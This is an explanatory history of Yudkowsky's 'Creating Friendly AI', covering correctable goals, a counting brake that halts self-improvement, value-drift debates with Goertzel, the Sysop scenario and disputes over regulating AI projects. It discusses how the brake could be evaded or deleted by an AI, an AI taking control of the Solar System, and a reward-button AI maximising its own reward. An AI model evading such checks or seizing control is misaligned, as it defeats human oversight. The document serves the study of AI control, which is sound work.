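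The idea rests on the rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. An AI that applied this rule to itself would trace its goals back to its programmers, then to human evolution, and then to chemicals that had no values. Yudkowsky said he was "slightly shaky" on what should happen at that point. He settled on a process called "renormalization", in which the AI uses its philosophy as a whole to judge each part, without any absolute foundation. People revise their beliefs in much the same way, and it can work well when most of the system is sound. But if the principles the AI judges by are flawed, it may examine itself and miss the flaw. Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI could handle any moral problem a human could, but he called this conclusion "still very tentative".

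An AI can also accept repairs too late to prevent harm. In a later version of the mommy-and-daddy conversation, the AI cheerfully agrees to revise its goals, then apologizes because it has already transformed the Midwest. In Yudkowsky's final version, the AI asks first because it has learned that waiting a few extra seconds does little harm if it is right and prevents a great deal of harm if it is wrong.

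### The brake

All of this would take years to build, and an AI might begin to improve quickly before it was finished. Yudkowsky therefore proposed a simple brake for any self-improving program, however primitive. The program would count its own improvements, such as each new heuristic or successful adjustment, and the programmers would regularly check its work and reset the count. If a normal day brought 1,000 improvements, the brake would work like this:

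| Improvements since the last check | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 | The AI stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The AI saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down if it hasn't done so |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 leaves room for automatic learning. The program would check the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. The brake would trigger after fifty days' worth of normal progress, however long that progress took.

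Yudkowsky called this brake "only a makeshift safeguard". It counts improvements but does not measure their size, so it could miss an AI that made a few enormous ones, or one that reached general intelligence within the first 50,000. An AI might also mistake the brake for a bug and delete it. Once the AI was smart enough to notice the brake, it would have to agree with it. The programmers would explain that too much self-improvement without outside guidance could make a future version unFriendly, so that past 50,000 improvements the AI would see further ones as slightly undesirable. Yudkowsky thought external reference semantics was enough for an AI to accept this explanation, even if it could not have worked it out alone.

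Yudkowsky's example of a project with no safeguard against a hard takeoff was Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's self-modifying program. He argued that there was a tiny chance of a takeoff when Lenat first switched it on, and that none happened only because it turned out to be impossible. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They allegedly put the chance at three in a million and still took it seriously enough to do the calculations. As far as he knew, nobody had considered the risk from Eurisko.

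The physicists could work from known physics, but Lenat could not have done a similar calculation because nobody had a theory that predicted when a self-improving program would take off. This strengthens the case for a brake that is easy to build, because its builders don't need to know how likely a takeoff is.

### Would Friendliness last?

Ben Goertzel liked CFAI, and its opening page quotes him calling it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". But he doubted that an AI's concern for humans would last, as his remark about 99 generations of machines had shown.

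Yudkowsky replied that an AI uses its present goals to decide whether to change them. He had had this argument with people so often that he wrote it out as a dialogue. The other person keeps insisting that the AI will find some behavior useful, such as hitting back when attacked, and will turn it into an instinct because instincts are faster. Yudkowsky answers that the instinct would save perhaps a millisecond but would also make the AI hit back when doing so harmed people, which a Friendly AI would see as a bad trade. Concern for humans could not lose priority to competing goals because the AI would have no such goals.

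This works against changes that the AI understands and chooses, but less well against mistakes. If each redesign had a 99% chance of preserving Friendliness, and the AI could never recover from a failure, it would have only a 37% chance of remaining Friendly through 99 redesigns. Yudkowsky was counting on later versions to notice and repair earlier errors, which they could do only if those errors hadn't removed their desire to make repairs.

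Goertzel (2002) made a fuller objection in an essay that credits the SL4 discussions. He argued that minds naturally put their most abstract ideas at the top of the goal system and more concrete ones below. He considered "Be good to humans" quite concrete, and not an obvious thing for a nonhuman mind to care about most. He expected self-modification to rearrange the AI's values into the more natural order, overturning Friendliness. He granted that this was intuition and that nobody had a scientific framework for estimating the odds. Goertzel thought the danger was extremely large, while Yudkowsky seemed to think it was small.

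Goertzel preferred to build in abstract values, such as creating new patterns and preserving old ones, and to teach the AI to value life and happiness through experience. In his system, Novamente, teachers would do this by increasing the activity of a "PleasureNode" when the AI was around happy people. His early prototypes gave his view some practical support, because they needed a built-in goal of keeping themselves healthy. They had to treat using up all their memory as bad immediately, without first reasoning that it would be bad for others. CFAI similarly allows programmers to tell a young AI that a behavior serves Friendliness before the AI can understand why. The AI could then avoid running out of memory without valuing its health as an end in itself.

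Goertzel's plan may give an AI more stable values, but they are not the values that protect people. An AI could keep creating new patterns forever after losing interest in human happiness. Goertzel gave only "a prayer of survival" to the teachable values, which mattered most to humans.

### What Yudkowsky changed his mind about

By 2004 Yudkowsky had a different view of which problem was hard. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described keeping a well-specified goal stable through self-modification, Goertzel's main worry, as relatively straightforward in theory. The hard part was specifying a goal that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. An AI trained to make humans smile, for instance, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI whose goal was a reward button might fill it with ever-larger records of its own reward. Any plan that teaches values through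 a pleasure signal faces this second danger.

Yudkowsky also gave up CFAI's working definition of Friendliness. In 2001 he had assumed that a Friendly AI would mostly fulfill individual people's wishes and protect them from anything they didn't consent to, and had suggested that individual choice might be the only thing that mattered. He now argued that this could not be the starting rule, because the programmers would have to decide in advance who counted as an individual and how conflicting wishes should interact, and a system made of separate wishes would have no way to revise those decisions. Babies were a hard case because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that followed only the baby's own wishes might turn it into something else.

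Yudkowsky proposed instead that the AI start from what humanity as a whole would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, a person who asks for box A because they think it contains a diamond really wants box B if the diamond is there. The AI would extend this reasoning to everyone and act where people's improved wishes agreed. People might then choose a world based on individual wishes, whereas if they started with such a world, it would be hard to choose anything else. Yudkowsky was not sure of this either, and wrote that he might scrap the idea in 2005.

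Yudkowsky later wrote of the theory he had begun at about twenty that he had not got it right on the first try, "not even close", and that he had made up silly names for things because he didn't know the standard ones. He still stood by his starting question of what would happen if the programmers got it wrong. He also still aimed to give the AI a goal that people could correct and that would remain correctable as the AI rewrote itself.

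Other researchers have since studied machines that are uncertain of their goals. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues analyzed an "off-switch game", in which a robot doesn't know whether a person would like its plan. If it expects the person to allow good plans and stop bad ones, it does better by leaving the off switch enabled. The advantage disappears once the robot knows what the person wants, which is close to the problem Yudkowsky had described at the Bayesian Boundary.

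## What was the Sysop scenario, and who objected to it?

If CFAI's design worked, it would produce an AI more powerful than any government. Yudkowsky called the first such AI the "Transition Guide", because it would steer the world through the Singularity, and he expected it to become a "Sysop", computer slang for a system operator. A Sysop would run all the matter in the Solar System much as an operating system runs a computer, and would stop anyone from coercing anyone else. The idea fills only a few pages of CFAI, but members of the Extropians and SL4 lists argued about it from September 2000 until at least June 2002.

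### What the Sysop would do

In Yudkowsky's description, the Transition Guide would develop nanotechnology by the quickest available route after a hard takeoff. It would then turn itself into a Sysop, spread nanobots or something more advanced across the Earth, and offer everyone the chance to "upload", meaning move their mind onto a computer, and receive a six-billionth of the Solar System. Anyone could choose to stay on Earth instead, perhaps only while thinking it over.

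A six-billionth of the Solar System has about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, though nearly all of that matter is in the Sun. People who stayed behind would keep the Earth. Yudkowsky thought this fair if their share of humanity was at least as large as Earth's share of the Solar System's mass, or only about 18,000 people.

Uploaded people could copy themselves very quickly, so redividing everything for each new person might end with humanity "cloning itself into abject poverty" within seconds. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the matter once, and requiring anyone who created a new person to give that person enough computing power to live on. Otherwise people could do almost anything with their share. If someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbor's house, the Sysop would return an error message.

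### A prediction about the AI's choice

CFAI does not tell programmers to build a Sysop. Becoming a Sysop could only be a subgoal of Friendliness, and the AI would drop that subgoal if it stopped expecting it to help people. Yudkowsky listed claims that would count against the scenario if they were true. One was that no single entity can be trusted with power, in which case a Friendly AI should leave room for many independent civilizations.

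In September 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that "building a Sysop instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights" was the best world he could attempt to create. By March 2001, he described the Sysop as a prediction that followed from his model of reality and said it was "*not* intrinsic to Friendliness".

The later position leaves less for the programmers to decide but is harder to criticize, because proving that a Sysop would be bad would only show that a Friendly AI wouldn't become one. The programmers would still release an AI that could take control of the Solar System. Yudkowsky saw no good reason for it not to do so, since he thought people fear power because humans evolved to abuse it. He admitted that this view depended on humans being the only minds that power corrupts.

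### Why one Sysop and not many?

Yudkowsky's main comparison was with Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in independent communities called "polises". He complained that Egan never explains why the polises are all peaceful. If weapons beat defenses, he argued, one aggressor can destroy everyone else. If defenses beat weapons, a ruling class can create and torture trillions of people inside its own polis, and nobody outside can stop it. He compared a series of independent AIs to a deck of cards, where anyone who keeps turning over cards will eventually reach the ace of spades.

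Some made-up numbers, which are not Yudkowsky's, help to test this. Suppose that each AI has an independent 2% chance of turning out bad. The chance that 50 of them include at least one bad AI is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The advantage of a single Sysop with the same 2% chance of being bad depends on whether attack or defense wins. If one aggressor can defeat all the others, everyone loses 64% of the time with 50 AIs and 2% of the time with one. If defense wins, each bad AI controls only its own territory. With 50 equal territories, the expected share of the Solar System under a bad AI is 2%, the same as with a single Sysop. In that case, the Sysop makes it much more likely that nobody suffers, but brings a 2% chance that everyone does, with nowhere to escape to and nobody left to help.

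The case for a Sysop is therefore much stronger if attack beats defense. Even then, 49 good AIs might together defeat one bad one. The 64% figure also assumes that the AIs fail independently. If they were all copies of one design, they would probably share its flaws, and the risk from having many would be closer to the risk from having one.

Yudkowsky did not think a group of AIs would be more trustworthy than a single AI. He argued that groups of people can correct an individual's errors because individuals rationalize their own, and that a Friendly AI wouldn't rationalize. But AIs from different teams would have different bugs, so they might catch each other's mistakes. Yudkowsky instead proposed to lower the risk with "wisdom tournaments", in which a copy of the AI would have to make the right moral decisions with false information, deliberately added bugs and half its mind switched off.

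Goertzel had considered a similar problem in a book excerpt that he posted to SL4 on October 1, 2000, and that Atkins forwarded to the Extropians. He wrote that one selfish AI in a community of compassionate ones could "make itself king". A global authority might prevent this, but he called that "benevolent fascism" and thought it would never work because nobody owned the Internet. He preferred that the other AIs refuse to deal with selfish ones, though he expected the selfish ones to learn to hide their selfishness. Ostracism works only against an AI that needs something from the others, so it fits the gradual growth Goertzel expected but would do little to stop an AI that had already gone through a hard takeoff.

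### Could anyone know what it would do?

Eugene Leitl, an Extropians member interested in molecular electronics, doubted that anyone could predict what such an AI would do. On September 18, 2000, in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Leitl (2000) demanded proof that the AI would keep to its constraints while it grew by many orders of magnitude. He asked how one piece of code could predict what another would do in all circumstances, and what would happen if distant parts of the Sysop disagreed. He also asked how large the Sysop would be and what resources it would leave for everyone else.

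Yudkowsky replied the same day that he was not proposing to predict the AI's growth or prove anything formally. He argued that people can tell a skyscraper from a hut without an exact definition of either, and that programmers who built an AI "right smack in the middle" of the space of friendly minds would not need to worry about where that space ended. He expected parts of a Sysop to disagree about goals no more than they would about arithmetic.

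That evening Gingell restated the dispute more clearly than Yudkowsky or Leitl had. He pictured every possible mind with an arrow pointing to the successor it would design. In Yudkowsky's view, the friendly minds form a basin, and an AI that starts near the middle stays inside it. In Leitl's, friendly and unfriendly minds are so closely intermixed that a rounding error in the first version could decide the outcome. Gingell found Leitl's view more plausible but did not claim to know which was right.

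Yudkowsky's skyscraper comparison works only if his own picture is right, because a skyscraper does not design the next skyscraper. Neither man had evidence about the real arrangement. CFAI, published nine months later, described correctable goals that would in effect build the basin by leading an AI back toward the middle after an error.

On September 25, Leitl left the thread, complaining that he had received remarks about his mental abilities instead of technical answers. The complaint was partly unfair, since Yudkowsky had answered him point by point a week earlier. But Yudkowsky had not said how much of the Solar System's computing power a Sysop would need.

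### What would a Sysop forbid?

The argument resumed on the Extropians list on March 15, 2001. In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected that the Sysop would tell him what he couldn't do with computing material that his own nanobots had built. In the same thread, Fehlinger quoted Yudkowsky's "Standing Challenge" to such critics, which was to name "one concrete thing" that they should be able to do but that a Sysop would prevent.

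Other members offered test cases. Justin Corwin wanted to simulate some roughly human-level minds for a game theory experiment that would hurt most of them, and then delete them. Yudkowsky asked whether Corwin would like to turn out to be a simulation with no rights. Robert Bradbury proposed manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would self-destruct after 24 hours, with a built-in memory of agreeing to it. Yudkowsky answered, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure."

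Corwin's case is fairly easy for anyone who thinks simulated people have rights. Bradbury's is much harder, because a rule against coercion doesn't settle whether a person's consent counts when somebody else built that consent into them. A Sysop would have to decide such questions for the whole Solar System.

Fehlinger also thought that a Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients to defeat conspiracies. If that took more computing power than all of them had combined, the Sysop would use more than half of the total. An ordinary operating system needs far less because it mostly checks what programs try to do to each other. But a Sysop would also have to recognize torture inside a program that affected nothing outside itself, and no general method can determine what every possible program will do. It could refuse any program it didn't understand, but it would then block some harmless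 ones, and running one of those would be a good answer to the Standing Challenge.

Fehlinger also asked whether people could leave, individually or all together. Yudkowsky replied that under pressures great enough to break the scenario, the AI would stop being a Sysop and anyone could leave, but he described this as an extremely unlikely catastrophe. An unconditional right to leave would bring back the problem of the torturing polis, since a torturer could leave too.

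### Safety, liberty and enforcement

In December 2001, the Australian science-fiction writer Damien Broderick suggested other names for the Sysop on SL4, including "Custodian" and "Steward", and called the idea "rather offensive" under any name. Yudkowsky objected that these words described human authorities. He argued that people fear powerful minds because the only minds they know are human, but that a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be as dependable as a law of physics. Worley's alternative, the "Unix Scenario", gave the Sysop's job to an unconscious process. Yudkowsky thought this might cause less confusion, but he considered it less likely. He discussed the Sysop mainly to show that war between superintelligences had at least one possible solution.

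The next day, Jeff Bone argued about the scenario with Brian Atkins on SL4. In the passages Bone quoted, Atkins wrote that SIAI "is not about building a Sysop", and that an AI that stayed Friendly would not turn into something that wasn't worth the risks. Bone rightly called the second claim tautological, because it follows from the meaning of "Friendly" and gives no reason to expect the AI to stay that way.

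Atkins had also said that a Sysop was meant to create "the most perfect universe possible". Bone doubted that people could ever agree on what that meant, and he cited the loss of civil liberties after the September 11 attacks as an example of what people give up for safety. He thought complete safety was impossible because accidents alone would limit the average life to about 600 years. Atkins replied that preventing even 10% of bad events would be worthwhile. Bone still considered SIAI's plan the best available and told Atkins he was "rooting for you guys".

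Leitl raised another objection in June 2002, which would apply even to a well-meaning Sysop. He wrote that "absolute control and absolute enforcement is intrinsically evil". Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil too. He called changing people's thoughts "entirely evil", but saw no moral difference between making a gun fail and threatening the shooter with prison, except that the first works better and causes less fear. However, people threatened with prison can still break a bad law, and their disobedience sometimes helps to change it. Under perfect enforcement, they would have to rely on the Sysop to listen to their arguments and notice its own mistakes.

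By then Yudkowsky had stopped promoting the scenario. He told Leitl that he "should never have raised the damn subject" if it was going to keep people from understanding Friendly AI. His 2004 proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, no longer started from individual consent, the rule a Sysop would have enforced.

A similar dispute became public in November 2026, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic thought humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

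### Who should control AI projects?

Leitl's doubts about prediction had led him to ask whether anyone should be allowed to build a seed AI. When Atkins pointed out that there were no "Turing Police", the agency that polices AI in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, Leitl answered, "Perhaps there should be one." He said the debate had driven him to a position he "formerly wouldn't dream to hold", but that he had no plans to campaign for it because he was bad at politics and thought the threat was two or three decades away.

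On October 2, 2000, Atkins replied that SIAI should be the least of Leitl's worries because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming. This answered only one of Leitl's concerns. Two days later, Leitl conceded that people could at best delay the Singularity, but he thought its starting conditions would affect its early course.

CFAI's policy chapter argues against delay. More computing power makes AI easier to build, until any good hacker could do it, or AI could even appear by accident. It doesn't make Friendliness easier, because that depends on understanding. Yudkowsky therefore wanted someone to build Friendly AI soon after AI first became possible. As in his January 2000 plan, he also wanted it before nanotechnology, which a Friendly AI could help to make safe. But a delay could help if researchers improved their theories of Friendliness quickly enough.

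Yudkowsky had two main objections to Bill Joy's proposal to ban AI. Humanity was not united enough to do it, and a partial ban would leave the research to the countries and groups that cared least about Friendliness. He thought bans appealed to people because they wanted to escape risk completely. They might prefer a plan with a 5% chance of avoiding all danger and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction to a plan with a 20% risk of extinction, even though the first plan's overall risk is 85.5%. This is a good warning about wishful thinking, but it supports building AI only if that is less risky than trying to ban it, and he had no measurement of either risk.

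Yudkowsky expected regulation to fail for a different reason. Lawmakers would choose rules that sounded unbreakable, like Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, and these would not work on an AI that could rewrite itself. Even good rules would be hard to enforce, he argued, just as a law requiring modular code would force programmers who didn't understand the idea to write code that only looked modular. A review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board. He preferred to trust that the smartest researchers would have the most advanced projects, although he admitted elsewhere in the chapter that funding might matter more than intelligence.

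Yudkowsky's alternative was "selective support": choosing which technology should arrive first and speeding up its development. SIAI would build its own AI and persuade other projects to adopt Friendliness. He asked less of companies than of SIAI, partly because a business would not want its data-mining software to argue with the chief executive about layoffs. He wanted a company that thought its AI might surpass humans to add each structural safeguard one stage before it became necessary, and to teach the AI the 10% of Friendliness content that would provide 90% of the benefit.

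SIAI hoped to hire a "Friendship Evangelist" to help these companies. The Evangelist would stay out of SIAI's own development work and so could sign the companies' confidentiality agreements, which Yudkowsky, as SIAI's expected lead researcher, could not. Yudkowsky wanted any project in the middle of a hard takeoff to call the Evangelist. Unless society had become much calmer about the Singularity, he did not want the Evangelist to tell anyone else, including him, because he feared the news might start a worldwide panic. This secrecy would leave the public with no say in the most important event in its history.

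Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, criticized this part of the plan in May 2003 in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard 2003). He argued that the most powerful AIs would run on $5 billion computers, not researchers' $5,000 ones, and that the corporations and governments that owned them would give them goals such as profit or military power. He thought only a public movement and a regulatory agency could make these AIs protect everyone's interests. He also accused SIAI of "contempt for the democratic process" and complained that CFAI left key terms such as "valid" and "good" for the programmers or the AI to define.

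Yudkowsky answered, "There is nothing to fight over." He argued that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. Anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it values that represented all humanity, he said, and people who fought over the values without knowing how were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He admitted that CFAI was incomplete, and said no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood the problem deeply enough to write the guidelines themselves.

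Hibbard was right about who would build the most powerful systems. Large companies now train them in data centers that cost billions of dollars. Yudkowsky's reply also assumes too readily that a company able to give an AI fair values would do so. It might instead choose values that favored its owners. But if nobody knows how to reliably give an AI the values they choose, a regulator cannot fix that by requiring good ones.

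Hibbard pointed out that governments already regulated nuclear power, another dangerous technology with complicated designs. He later added that designers should have to convince regulators that their systems were safe, and that having to hide their computers and staff would slow down projects that refused to cooperate. He thought regulation could wait until machines showed real intelligence, because the Singularity would still be years or decades away. Goertzel, whom Hibbard quoted, identified this as the main disagreement, since regulation and careful review might work in a slow takeoff, but in a hard takeoff the government would have no time to begin.
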